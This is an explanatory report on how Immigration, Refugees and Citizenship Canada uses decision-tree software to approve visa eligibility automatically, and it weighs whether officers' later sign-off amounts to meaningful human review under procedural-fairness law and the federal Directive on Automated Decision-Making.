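# Automated eligibility approvals: whether officers' review is real and what procedural fairness requires

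## How an application is decided when software approves eligibility

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) is the federal department that decides applications to visit, study, work or settle in Canada. Since 2018 it has let software approve eligibility for some of them. The software picks out routine applications and records that the applicant meets the programme's requirements. An officer then runs other checks, such as for a criminal record, and signs the final decision. The software cannot refuse anyone, and applications it does not approve go to an officer for a full assessment.

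IRCC first used automated eligibility approvals for visitor visa applications from China and India, and has since extended them to spouses, refugee sponsors and several groups of workers. The officer who signs may replace the software's finding with a different one, but IRCC assigns that officer to check something else. People therefore disagree about whether the signature amounts to meaningful human review, which is review by a person who has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result, and who considers whether to do so. Much of that disagreement depends on how the process works, starting with what the software decides.

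### Two questions in one file

An applicant for a visitor visa, which Canadian law calls a temporary resident visa, must be found both eligible and admissible. Eligible means that the applicant meets the programme's requirements, and admissible means that nothing bars them from Canada. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021), which drew on interviews with immigration officials, traces both requirements to the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act.

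The main eligibility requirement for a visitor, in section 20(1)(b) of the Act, is to establish that they "will leave Canada by the end of the period authorized for their stay". Section 179 of the regulations makes this a condition of issuing the visa. Officers judge whether an applicant will leave from evidence such as savings, a job to go back to, family at home and earlier trips. Someone with no savings and no job who asks to tour Canada for six months may well fail on eligibility, though nobody suspects them of wrongdoing.

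Division 4 of Part 1 of the Act sets out the grounds of inadmissibility, which include security, human rights violations, crime, health, finances and misrepresentation. A prosperous business owner with a steady record of short trips abroad and a conviction for serious fraud would be eligible but inadmissible. Applicants bear the burden of proving eligibility, but they are admissible unless an officer finds a ground of inadmissibility.

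Section 22 of the Act combines both findings in one sentence, under which a person becomes a temporary resident if an officer is satisfied that, among other conditions, they have met the obligation to leave on time and are not inadmissible. IRCC itself split the work into two stages, one of which software can complete, under section 186.1, which permits automated systems to make decisions.

The eligibility and admissibility findings draw on much of the same evidence. Suppose an applicant attaches a forged letter from an employer confirming a post, a salary and three weeks' leave. The letter fails as evidence of eligibility because the applicant has not shown a job to return to. Submitting it is also misrepresentation, which under section 40 of the Act makes a person inadmissible, normally for five years. An officer who opens the letter during an admissibility check is therefore reading eligibility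 evidence, whatever the software has already recorded. An officer who does not open it will miss both problems. An applicant's finances are also relevant to both findings, because they help to show that a visit is plausible and temporary, and the Act separately bars people who cannot support themselves.

The software also uses information about admissibility. In its assessment of the tools for work permits inside Canada, IRCC (2023) stated that the tools do not assess admissibility, but that known admissibility concerns are among the criteria for sorting files, so that a complicated case reaches an officer with the right expertise at once. It added that officers must review all relevant information in the file, including additional documents. As described, the admissibility check therefore covers more than a search of criminal and security databases.

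Lawyers dispute the boundary between eligibility and admissibility. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, argues that a person coming for a time-limited purpose, such as a relative's wedding, should presumptively get a visa, and that the risk of their staying on illegally belongs to admissibility. If that were right, the software would be deciding part of admissibility, which IRCC claims to leave to officers. The wording of section 20(1)(b) favours IRCC, since it requires the applicant to establish that they will leave on time.

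### From submission to decision

A hypothetical applicant, a teacher in Chengdu, visited her daughter in Vancouver two years ago, went home on time, and now wants to visit again for three weeks. She completes the application and family-information forms, pays the fee, gives her biometrics and uploads her documents. According to the visitor visa overview in IRCC's (2025) briefing binder for its incoming minister, the department at this point collects applicants' identity details, marital status, travel, family, work and education history, purpose of visit and supporting documents. IRCC also shares information with allied governments to help it assess risk.

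Software first checks her file against a set of triage rules, which sort applications into groups that determine how, and by whom, IRCC processes them. IRCC calls these "officer rules" because experienced officers wrote them. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration firm's account of records released under access-to-information law, IRCC's Beijing office drew up the rules for China from statistics, industry trends and historical data. Those rules went into use in April 2018. The officer rules are meant to identify files that a person should handle. Nalbandian's examples are files with indications of criminality or a security threat, and those that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. If one of these rules flags the teacher's application, it leaves the automated route and an officer assesses everything.

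If none does, the file passes to a second set, the "model rules", which software derived from past decisions. These rules sort applications into three tiers. Tier 1 holds the simplest applications, Tier 3 the most complex, and Tier 2 the rest. Nalbandian's example of a Tier 1 applicant, a returning applicant with a positive travel history, closely resembles the teacher. Tao, a practising immigration lawyer who has obtained many of IRCC's internal records, reports in the master's thesis *Fair Process* (2025) that the China model used 5 rules to identify Tier 1 and 159 to identify the other two tiers.

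In Tier 1, the system approves eligibility based on the model, and no officer assesses it. Each day, IRCC sends a tenth of these files to a quality-assurance sample, in which officers decide eligibility again without being told that the software has approved it. For the other nine-tenths, the approval stands unless someone changes it. In Tiers 2 and 3, the model makes no finding, and an officer decides both eligibility and admissibility. Placement in Tier 2 or 3 does not mean that the model predicts refusal. IRCC has a similar tool for visitor records, which let visitors already in Canada stay longer, and it says officers approve most of the files that tool leaves to them.

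The teacher's file now goes to an officer. According to *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, IRCC's public account of these steps, the officer carries out the security and criminal background checks, makes the final decision, and "has the ability to overturn the tool's eligibility decision" while doing so. If the officer approves the application, the teacher submits her passport for inspection and IRCC places the visa in it. The ministerial binder describes this whole stage as "Manual review by officer". For a Tier 1 file, that description is accurate for admissibility, but it is accurate for eligibility only if the officer chooses to review it.

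Any refusal is made by an officer, and the teacher can apply to the Federal Court for judicial review of it. The court examines whether the decision was lawful, fair and reasonable, but does not decide the application itself. If she wins, a different officer usually reconsiders her file.

One ground she might raise is procedural fairness, the common-law duty to give a person affected by a decision a fair process. What the duty requires depends on the circumstances, and it generally requires more when the decision has more serious consequences. In *Luk v. Canada* (2024), summarised by Meurrens Law, the Federal Court held that using algorithms or artificial intelligence to process applications does not in itself breach that duty. Applicants have no reason to challenge a visa they received, so they are unlikely ever to bring a Tier 1 approval that ends in a visa before a judge.

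### How IRCC built the visitor-visa model

Nalbandian found that IRCC chose visitor visas for its first model because many of the applications are simple, the volume was growing, online applications from China and India supplied plenty of structured data, and a refusal harms the applicant less than it would in a permanent-residence case. She acknowledges, however, that the stakes are not low for someone trying to reach a dying relative. Tao makes the same point about travellers who need a visa to reach Canada and claim refugee protection.

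The model is a decision tree, built with an algorithm called C5.0 in IBM's SPSS software. A decision tree is a chain of either-or questions about an application. Each answer leads to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, and each file can reach only one leaf. The algorithm, rather than an officer or programmer, selects the questions by searching past applications, each labelled with its outcome, for those that best separate the approved from the refused.

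C5.0 measures separation by entropy, a number for how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of the files in a group ended in approval, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when all the outcomes are the same and 1 when they split evenly. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers approved 800 of 1,000 past applications. The entropy of the whole group is 0.72. Now ask whether the applicant had held a Canadian visa before. Say 400 had, of whom 396 got approval, and 600 had not, of whom 404 did. The first group has an entropy of 0.08 and the second 0.91, and the average weighted by size is 0.58. The question has reduced the mixture by 0.14. The algorithm makes this kind of comparison across the available questions (with an adjustment for questions that split the files into many small groups), takes the best, and starts again inside each branch.

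In this example, 99 per cent of the returning visitors had been approved, which matches the confidence threshold that, according to Tao, IRCC set for Tier 1. He gives a refusal rate of 40 per cent for Tier 3 of the China model, so six in ten past applicants comparable to those now called "complex" still received their visas.

A 99 per cent threshold is demanding, but the strength of the evidence for each rule depends on how many past files it is based on. A leaf with 10,000 past applications and 100 refusals is solid evidence. A leaf with 100 applications and one refusal also meets the threshold, but the true refusal rate for such applicants could plausibly be as high as 5 per cent. The number of files matters more when refusals are rare in the historical data. IRCC keeps the rules confidential to prevent fraud, so outsiders cannot check how many files support each one.

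The label on each past file also records only what an officer decided at the time. The model estimates whether an officer would approve a similar application, as IRCC itself describes it, rather than whether the visitor will go home. If officers in those years were too generous or too harsh towards some group, the tree cannot detect it. However, IRCC also tracks adverse behaviour by people it has admitted and uses that to reconsider how it applies the model.

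Accounts of the training data differ slightly. Nalbandian describes applications "approved from 2015-2017", after IRCC had discarded those of poor quality. Tao and Meurrens Law, working from the department's privacy assessment, describe a decision tree whose leaves stand for acceptance or refusal, and training such a tree requires examples of both. Most likely, the data covered applications decided in those years, whether approved or refused. IRCC's analysts built hundreds of candidate models in this way and kept the one that performed best.

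The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, reviewed the work in 2018. In the passage Nalbandian quotes, the council called the methodology "excellent" and found that it followed the steps a machine-learning project needs to succeed. The review endorses how IRCC built the model, but it is not evidence of what officers do with a file once the software has approved it, because it took place before the first launch.

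The 2018 review also predates the rules that now govern such systems. Canada's Treasury Board has since issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This scored questionnaire determines each system's impact level and the safeguards that apply to it. IRCC acknowledges in the catalogue entry for its assessment of this model, *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), that the 2018 review does not cover everything the Directive requires. Tao points out that IRCC published the review only in January 2025. He also objects that the peer reviews IRCC releases tend to be short summaries written by the department that wants to use the system.

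Once in use, the rules stay fixed until IRCC changes them, as it did for China and India in January 2022. They are if-then statements that a reviewer can read, and on that basis IRCC maintains that it uses no "black box" technology to decide applications.

IRCC's vocabulary is hard to follow. In *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, the department denies using "intelligent automation", which it defines as automation that uses AI for learning and decision-making. Yet in *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a question in Parliament, IRCC listed its model for spouses in Canada as using artificial intelligence. The two statements are consistent only if "intelligent automation" means software that keeps learning while in use. Machine learning produced many of the rules, but the live system applies them without changing them.

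### The programmes covered, and three designs

The visitor-visa model spread in stages. In January 2022, IRCC extended it to all applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). The table below follows IRCC's list, *Uses of technology across the department*, with launch dates from the 2026 briefing note. Where the note gives no date, the table shows when IRCC released the impact assessment.

| Application | What the software can approve | Who or what produced the rules | Date |
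|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa from outside Canada | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning | 2018 (China, India); January 2022 (all other countries) |
| Visitor record | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning | October 2022 |
| Spouse or partner in Canada | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning | Spring 2021 |
| Spouse or partner abroad | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning | May 2024 |
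| Privately sponsored refugee | The sponsor's part only | Officers | Assessment December 2022 |
| Work-permit extension and post-graduation work permit | Eligibility | Officers | Assessment September 2023 |
| International Experience Canada work permit (mostly young people on working holidays) | Eligibility | Officers | Late 2023 |
| Emergency travel for Ukrainians (temporary measure) | Eligibility, admissibility and final approval | Officers | Assessment January 2023 |
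| Electronic travel authorization, for visitors who need no visa | Eligibility, admissibility and final approval | Officers | Predates impact assessments |

IRCC may be developing or already using another system. In November 2025 it released an impact assessment for a Study Permit Extension Eligibility Model (IRCC, 2025). According to the trade site Immigration News Canada, the model instantly approves routine eligibility requirements. The model is not in IRCC's list or among the projects in the February 2026 briefing note, so the assessment alone does not establish that it is in use.

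In most rows of the table, as in the teacher's application, software approves eligibility, then an officer decides admissibility and signs. An internal governance document that Tao obtained describes the model for spouses in Canada as involving "instant eligibility approvals without officer review" and classes it as a higher-risk use that calls for heavier governance. The department's public pages describe the same step less bluntly. The software does less in the refugee programme, where it can approve the sponsor but an officer assesses both the refugee's eligibility and admissibility.

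Under the Ukrainian measure and the electronic travel authorization, software approves admissibility as well as eligibility for some applicants and issues the final approval, with no officer involved. The question of whether an officer's review is meaningful therefore does not arise for those files. IRCC uses this design only with rules that officers wrote.

For study permits, by contrast, the software only sorts files by complexity so that they reach officers with suitable experience. IRCC's example of a less complex file is one from an applicant under 21 who has supplied every required document and has no adverse information on record. An officer still decides eligibility, admissibility and the final outcome. IRCC does not have to complete an impact assessment for this kind of tool because it neither makes nor recommends a decision about the applicant.

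Chinook, the tool that has drawn the most attention from the press and the courts, is a spreadsheet program based on Microsoft Excel and fits none of these designs. IRCC introduced it in 2018 and extended it to all its offices in July 2019. It displays information from many applications on one screen so that an officer can work through them quickly, and it covers visitor visas, study permits and work permits applied for abroad. It also helps the officer draft notes and offers standard wording for refusals. When officers open the program, they see a warning that the display does not replace reviewing documents and that they should write an individual note where the standard one does not match their reasons. Meurrens Law quotes this warning from an affidavit IRCC filed in court.

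IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Tao accepts that Chinook differs from the eligibility models but doubts that the distinction is so clear. He reports that one module displays computer-generated annotations about each case, and that Treasury Board officials told IRCC that risk flags in another module might count as automated decision-making. IRCC deletes the spreadsheets daily and does not add them to the record in its case management system, so little remains to examine afterwards. IRCC lists an impact assessment for Chinook as in progress.

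A visitor-visa application can pass through both kinds of software. The model approves eligibility, and Chinook displays the file to the officer who checks admissibility. Of the two, only the model makes a decision about the applicant. Chinook affects how much of the file the officer sees at a glance and how much takes an extra step to open.

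## The case that officers keep control

IRCC's defence of its eligibility tools is that software may approve part of an application, but only an officer may refuse one. If this is true, nobody is refused a visa because of the software, and how closely officers re-read the approvals matters much less.

In its February 2026 briefing note for the minister, IRCC calls its automated systems "by and large, facilitative". They cannot refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. When eligibility is approved automatically, an officer still decides the application, and in January 2022 IRCC listed the officer's power to overturn an eligibility finding among its safeguards.

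The promise not to recommend refusals matters because a tool that recommended them could influence officers while leaving them formally in charge. IRCC does use machine learning to look for fraud. Its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, launched in 2023, finds patterns in files where officers confirmed that someone had tried to misuse a programme, for instance with a forged document. The department uses those patterns to select incoming applications for further verification. IRCC says that the deciding officers do not receive the tool's outputs directly and that the tool does not automatically put a red flag on anyone's file.

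IRCC takes similar precautions with the tools that approve eligibility for work permits inside Canada. Officers receive a spreadsheet showing the triage result and key facts from each application. According to IRCC's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for those tools, the department presents the result neutrally and trains officers not to let it sway them. The user manual also states that the triage groups give no guidance on an applicant's risk. These measures are meant to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

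IRCC also argues that automation lets officers spend more time on the files that most need their judgement. Its example of routine files is visitor-visa applications from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. If officers spend less time confirming that these applicants will probably go home after their visit, they have more time for harder applications, such as one with a doubtful bank statement.

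### The 87 per cent figure

IRCC supports the claim about officers' time with a single number. In January 2022, it announced that routine files "can be assessed 87% faster using the system". *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), IRCC's briefing for a parliamentary committee that May, is narrower and says that non-complex files can be "assessed for eligibility 87% faster". The figure covers one stage of one group of visitor-visa files. It does not mean that applicants wait 87 per cent less time, and IRCC claims only that some get decisions sooner.

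Cutting the time spent on eligibility by 87 per cent saves a much smaller share of the time spent on the whole file. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer used to spend ten minutes on eligibility and ten on everything else. If eligibility takes 87 per cent less time, it falls to 1.3 minutes and the whole file to 11.3, a saving of about 44 per cent. These figures exclude time in the queue. "87% faster" could also mean that officers get through 87 per cent more files an hour, which would cut the ten minutes only to about 5.3.

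IRCC gives no method, sample or baseline for the figure in either document, although the Government of Canada's web page on the department's safeguards, *Using technology responsibly*, says that IRCC carries out or commissions studies of how much time its tools save. The figure dates from when the model covered only China and India, so it may not hold for other countries. It is also unclear why the saving is not closer to 100 per cent, since officers do not assess eligibility on most of these files. This is a guess, but the tenth of the files that officers decide again for quality assurance could account for most of the gap.

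Whatever the exact figure, the time saved is time officers no longer spend assessing eligibility. Most of the saving would disappear if they routinely repeated the assessment. The saving therefore supports IRCC's claim about efficiency but also makes it less likely that officers usually reassess eligibility. IRCC can accept this if approvals need less review than refusals.

### Why an approval may need less review

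The argument for treating approvals differently from refusals is that procedural fairness exists to protect people from decisions that harm their interests. A refused applicant may lose a job, a term of study or a last visit to a parent, and so needs a decision-maker who has considered the evidence. Finding an applicant eligible takes nothing away from them. If software can make only that finding, the usual reason for having a person review its decisions is much weaker.

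Let *p* be the chance that an officer who assessed an application in full would find the applicant eligible. Without the software, the applicant's chance of success is *p*. With it, the chance is still *p* if the software does not approve the application. If the software does approve it, the chance is 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that an officer overturns the approval. An officer who would overturn the approval would presumably have found the applicant ineligible in a full assessment, so *q* is at most 1 − *p*, and the applicant's chance is at least *p*. The software therefore lowers no applicant's chance of success and raises it for many.

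The same reasoning weakens the case for having officers re-examine these approvals for the applicant's sake. The software has already given the most favourable answer available on eligibility, so a second look can only confirm or reverse it. More thorough review would correct mistakes made in applicants' favour, so applicants would, if anything, prefer less of it.

One premise is that *p* stays the same for the files left to officers. If officers become more suspicious of an application because the software did not approve it, some applicants are worse off even though the software did not refuse anyone.

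The argument also deals only with fairness to applicants. To protect the immigration system, Parliament requires visitors to show that they will leave on time, and a mistaken approval defeats that purpose without harming the applicant. In its work-permit assessment, IRCC describes having to reconcile faster processing with "proper due diligence in adjudicating applications". People who want human review to protect the programme will not be satisfied that applicants like the result, so IRCC has to give them evidence that the approvals are accurate.

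### How the Directive sets the level of human involvement

Federal policy also adjusts its safeguards to the harm a decision can do. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires an individual explanation only when a client is denied something or faces regulatory action.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers partial automation, including cases where an officer makes the final decision, so IRCC cannot avoid it by having an officer sign at the end. The directive also covers systems that use rules written by staff, so it applies to the work-permit tools even though IRCC built them without machine learning.

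The Algorithmic Impact Assessment assigns each system one of four levels. The table combines the 2023 rule on human involvement with the score ranges in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), the current guide to the questionnaire.

| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Share of maximum score | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none; reversible and brief | 0–25% | No direct involvement required |
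| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | No direct involvement required |
| III | High; can be difficult to reverse, and ongoing | 51–75% | Specific points for human intervention; a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | Same as Level III |

In IRCC's assessment of the tools for work permits inside Canada, answers that indicated risk added up to a raw impact score of 52, and answers about safeguards added up to a separate mitigation score of 35. Under the current guide, a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points gets 15 per cent off its raw score. IRCC got no reduction, so its final score of 52 put the tools at Level 2.

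| Part of the questionnaire | Points | Answers that added most |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 22 | Uses personal information (4); draws on several sources (4); connects to other IT systems (4); security classification of the data (3) |
| Automation and its effects | 20 | Requires judgement or discretion (4); a different part of the organisation built it (4); five ratings of "little to no impact" (5 in all) |
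| Reasons and risk profile | 9 | Stakes of the decisions are very high (4); intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3) |
| Type of decision | 1 | Immigration services (1) |

Data handling is the largest part of the score. A tool that made the same findings from a single database, with no connection to other systems, would score lower even though it would matter just as much to applicants. The officer's role barely affects the score. IRCC earned 2 points for describing the tools as partial automation that supports an officer.

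Some of IRCC's answers are hard to reconcile. It agreed that the stakes of the decisions are "very high" and that the system makes assessments requiring judgement or discretion. It then chose "little to no impact" for rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health and well-being, economic interests and the environment. A work permit determines whether someone can lawfully earn a living in Canada, so it seems strange to rate the economic impact as "little to no".

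The questions behind these ratings concern the impact of the decision, but IRCC answered most of them by describing the impact of the tools, which "cannot refuse or recommend a refusal". It also counted only negative effects, although elsewhere in the same document it expects faster decisions to benefit applicants and employers. IRCC therefore relied on the asymmetry argument in its answers, rating the impact as low on the ground that the tools can only help. When it explained why the effects are reversible, however, it considered the decision on the whole application, noting that refused applicants may apply again within 90 days or go to the Federal Court.

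The low ratings probably did not determine the level. IRCC's assessment totalled 52 points, about 31 per cent of today's maximum of 169, though that maximum is only a rough guide because IRCC used an older version of the questionnaire. If each of the five "little to no impact" answers had added 4 points instead of 1, the total would have been 67, or about 40 per cent. That is still within Level II, since Level III would begin at 87 points, so the Directive would have required the same degree of human involvement.

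The mitigation score is equally weak evidence of how officers review individual files. Of its 35 points, 24 came from procedural-fairness measures, mostly audit trails, records of changes and similar controls. IRCC gained 2 points for letting people override the system and 1 for having a process to log when they do. It could earn all 3 without showing how often overrides happen.

According to the assessment, decisions at Level 2 "may be rendered without direct human involvement." IRCC placed its visitor-visa models at the same level, which it called moderate. The Directive's human-involvement rule therefore does not require an officer to sign these applications, and it would allow software to issue the final approval, as IRCC already does for some electronic travel authorizations. IRCC kept the officer when it designed the process. Immigration law may or may not separately require one.

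IRCC provides more human involvement than the rule requires, which helps its case. But because the rule doesn't require the additional involvement, it sets no standard for its quality, and IRCC can comply fully even if the officer never thinks about eligibility.

The Treasury Board has amended the Directive since 2023, most recently on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. It mentions no change to the human-involvement rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirms in its May 2026 guide that human involvement still increases at higher levels.

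An earlier draft of the reforms, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have continued to allow decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, while adding that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system. Departments would also have had to document overrides and use them to find problems. The draft called for people to review the system's decisions "for accuracy and appropriateness" only at Levels III and IV. That kind of review comes much closer to asking an officer to reconsider eligibility. The draft is not a reliable source for the wording now in force, because its section numbers do not match those in the May 2026 guide, which shows that the text was at least rearranged before adoption.

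### What the 2026 strategy promises

IRCC has since made broader promises in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Moosapeta and Shank (2026), in *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*, reported the strategy's release on 24 February. The department repeats that its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal, and commits to human oversight "every step of the way". It estimates from internal data that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. The total includes automation used to find patterns of fraud as well as automatic approvals.

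The strategy also contains the strongest statement of officer control in any of these documents. IRCC writes that AI can help assess eligibility and send straightforward, low-risk files to an officer for faster review, "with all outcomes subject to officer verification". This could mean that an officer checks every eligibility finding, which would go well beyond having the power to overturn one. It could also mean only that every file goes to an officer, who is free to check the finding.

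Other passages favour the weaker reading. IRCC promises that AI systems "never run autonomously", but explains this as supervision to make sure that they work as expected and comply with the rules, which a department can do without anyone reopening a particular file. The strategy also describes the software as validating eligibility "to help inform the officer's final decision", which makes it sound like advice that an officer has to weigh before acting on it. But in the briefing note from the same month, IRCC tells the minister that the visitor-visa models "automatically approve the eligibility portion" of some applications, and such an approval stands unless the officer decides to reopen it.

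## The case that the review is nominal

IRCC's critics accept that an officer may reopen an automatic eligibility approval. They argue that the review is nominal because the officer has little reason to do so, and therefore does not consider eligibility, which the software has already decided.

Much of the research behind this view comes from a small group of immigration lawyers. In 2021, an IRCC affidavit in a study-permit case, *Ocran*, revealed that officers were using Chinook, which most immigration lawyers had never heard of. Tao contacted another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, and they began investigating the department's tools. *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026) reports that their work led to the launch in October 2025 of AIMICI, the AI Monitor for Immigration in Canada and Internationally. This non-profit monitors public bodies' use of AI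 and has produced reports for courts and the Treasury Board Secretariat. IRCC told Tao and Ziaie Moayyed that the group's feedback was crucial to the department's 2026 AI strategy.

AIMICI's founders work closely together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Most of their clients have had applications refused or delayed, because travellers who get visas seldom need a lawyer. These critics therefore know about automatic approvals mainly from IRCC's documents.

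### Whether anyone considered eligibility

Suppose the teacher from Chengdu has retired and sold her flat since her last visit, and mentions both in a letter about her trip. The software approves her eligibility because of her travel history. The officer then finds no criminal record, security concern or false statement. Because the letter is honest, it gives no ground for finding her inadmissible, as a forged one would. It does bear on whether she will go home, but that matters only if the officer is thinking about eligibility.

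Tao writes that Tier 1 files "skip the eligibility review". Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer outside AIMICI, writes in *Techno-Centric Evolution of Discretionary-Decision Making in Canadian Immigration Law* that officers "do not revisit eligibility decisions at Tier I". He bases this on IRCC's documents about the early visitor-visa pilots. For Tiers 2 and 3, IRCC told officers to "exercise your judgement in making decisions" and to follow procedural fairness requirements. Bellissimo reads these instructions as applying to Tier 1 only if the admissibility check turned up information that called the automatic approval into question, so his "do not revisit" describes the usual case.

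Mangat (2025) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice*, writing that IRCC issues some approvals "without an officer ever opening the file". That fits some electronic travel authorizations but is too strong for visitor visas, where every file goes to an officer.

The model learned from officers' past decisions about other applicants, so those decisions are a weak basis for IRCC to argue that officers considered the current applicant's eligibility. Tao cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who points out that machine-learning systems group people by shared characteristics instead of assessing them as individuals. Bellissimo relies on *Hilewitz* to argue that the law requires individual assessment. In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada told officers to consider the person and not just the medical condition when deciding medical inadmissibility. But *Hilewitz* protected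 people from being kept out, so it offers little support for requiring an officer to assess each person individually before letting them in.

The public has a stronger complaint here than the applicant. Bellissimo quotes a paper by an IRCC official and a Department of Justice lawyer, who warned that automating approvals and always resolving borderline cases in the applicant's favour "can carry significant consequences". Their concern was IRCC's duty to protect the health, safety and security of Canadians.

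### A power that nothing prompts officers to use

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports from IRCC's impact assessment of the visitor-visa model that officers may revisit eligibility if they encounter information that affects it. A mistaken approval therefore stands unless the admissibility check exposes the mistake and the officer acts on it.

If *p* is again the applicant's chance of success in a full assessment, the chance of an overturn is roughly

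*q* = (1 − *p*) × *d* × *a*,

where *d* is the chance that the admissibility check exposes the problem and *a* is the chance that the officer then acts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software approves 10,000 applicants, of whom a full assessment would reject 100. If the check exposes one problem in five and officers act on half of those, they overturn 10 approvals and the other 90 stand. Clear authority to overturn approvals can raise *a*, but it makes no difference to the 80 applications in which the officer never saw a problem.

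The available figures do not show how many mistakes officers catch. Bellissimo reports that of 160,000 Chinese applications sorted by the software, 55,000 received automatic eligibility approvals, and 99 per cent of these were approved after the admissibility check. The remaining 550 or so might all have failed on admissibility, so they do not prove that officers reconsidered eligibility. Nor does the low number prove that officers ignored it, because IRCC set a 99 per cent approval rate as the threshold for Tier 1, and a full assessment might have produced about as many refusals.

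Tao describes the officer's role using a distinction drawn by Paul Daly, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. A person is "in the loop" if they make the final decision and "on the loop" if the machine does the work unless they intervene. By these definitions, an officer with a Tier 1 file is in the loop for the visa but only on the loop for eligibility.

Daly also doubts that adding a person makes a process fair unless that person fully understands how the machine reached its conclusion and has the authority to change it. IRCC's officers have that authority, but they are not told how the software reached its conclusion. According to Das and colleagues, the department states in its assessment that officers will not know the triage rules or be told about the system's analysis. This is meant to keep the software from influencing them, and it works well when an officer assesses eligibility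 from scratch, but an officer who does not do so has no reasoning from the software to question.

Hiding the analysis may not hide the result because, as Tao observes, the work an officer has to do on a file reveals its tier. An officer who receives a visitor-visa file for admissibility alone can infer that the software has approved eligibility. Knowing this could encourage automation bias, or what the legal scholar Katie Szilagyi, whom Tao cites, calls automation complacency, in which people juggling several tasks come to rely on the system instead of their own judgement. Tao warns in The Registrar's *Humanizing Immigration Through Technology* that people in the loop may "simply act as rubber stamps". He adds that they may bring their own biases, so he does not assume that more human involvement always makes decisions fairer.

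### How sorting distributes attention

Bellissimo argues that triage may itself be a "proxy decision" that influences the officer who later signs. Ziaie Moayyed makes a similar argument by comparing two models of decision-making. In the traditional model, an officer reviews the documents, weighs them against the legal requirements and decides. In her "H+ADM" (human plus automated decision-making) model, software has already set some files aside for light treatment and others for closer scrutiny. Tao, who adopts these models in his thesis, concludes that technology now directs who performs which task and limits the decisions they can make.

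IRCC replies that sorting files is not the same as recommending an outcome. Karina Juma, another founder of AIMICI, rejects this distinction. Mach reports her view that software has in effect made a recommendation if the way it sorts or presents information leads an officer to a result they would not otherwise have reached.

Automatic approval clearly changes some outcomes under Juma's test, because it lets through applicants whom an officer would have rejected after a full assessment. This is consistent with IRCC's claim that the software does not refuse anyone, but it contradicts any suggestion that sorting is purely administrative.

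It is harder to show that sorting hurts the applicants whose eligibility is left for officers to assess. An officer asked to decide eligibility can guess that the software did not approve the file, although the quality-assurance sample makes this less certain. If a tenth of the 55,000 Chinese approvals went into that sample, officers would have assessed eligibility on those 5,500 files and about 105,000 from the other tiers. Officers who assumed that the software had not approved a file would be right about 95 per cent of the time, but they would not necessarily hold the lack of approval against the applicant.

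In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk. She cites internal figures suggesting they spend under two minutes on each temporary-residence application. However, the visitor-visa model sorts files by complexity, and risk flags can come from other tools. She has also seen language about risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. That could mean flags influence officers without being mentioned in the notes, or that they seldom matter.

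Bellissimo also raises a concern about updates to the model. If the software wrongly approves someone and no officer notices, the approval could enter the data as a success and make similar approvals more likely in future. Das and colleagues report that the National Research Council's review endorsed retraining the models every three months, and such errors could spread each time. IRCC could avoid much of this problem by retraining only on files in which officers had decided eligibility themselves, including those in the quality-assurance sample. Its tracking of visitors who break their conditions also helps, but only when the department learns of their conduct.

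### Claims that outsiders cannot check

IRCC is secretive about much more than its triage rules, which it withholds to prevent fraud. Tao found that departments had published very few of the peer reviews and gender-based analyses that should accompany their impact assessments. People who file access-to-information requests often face long delays and receive heavily redacted pages.

The fear of fraud justifies keeping only some of this secret. A fraudster could exploit knowing that a certain travel history leads to automatic approval, but would learn much less from the number of approvals that officers overturned last year. The public could learn a good deal from that number about whether officers use their power to overturn approvals. IRCC has a process for logging overrides but does not appear to publish such a figure.

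Petra Molnar, of York University's Refugee Law Lab, focuses on private companies. Bellissimo quotes her warning that intellectual-property law and commercial confidentiality can shield source code and training data from public scrutiny. In Daily Hive's *Canada is using AI to speed up immigration applications*, she adds that undisclosed contracts make it almost impossible for lawyers and applicants to find out how decisions are made. Her argument applies best to technology the government buys, such as facial recognition. IRCC built the visitor-visa model itself and its rules are readable, so the main obstacle to outside scrutiny is the department's decision not to release them.

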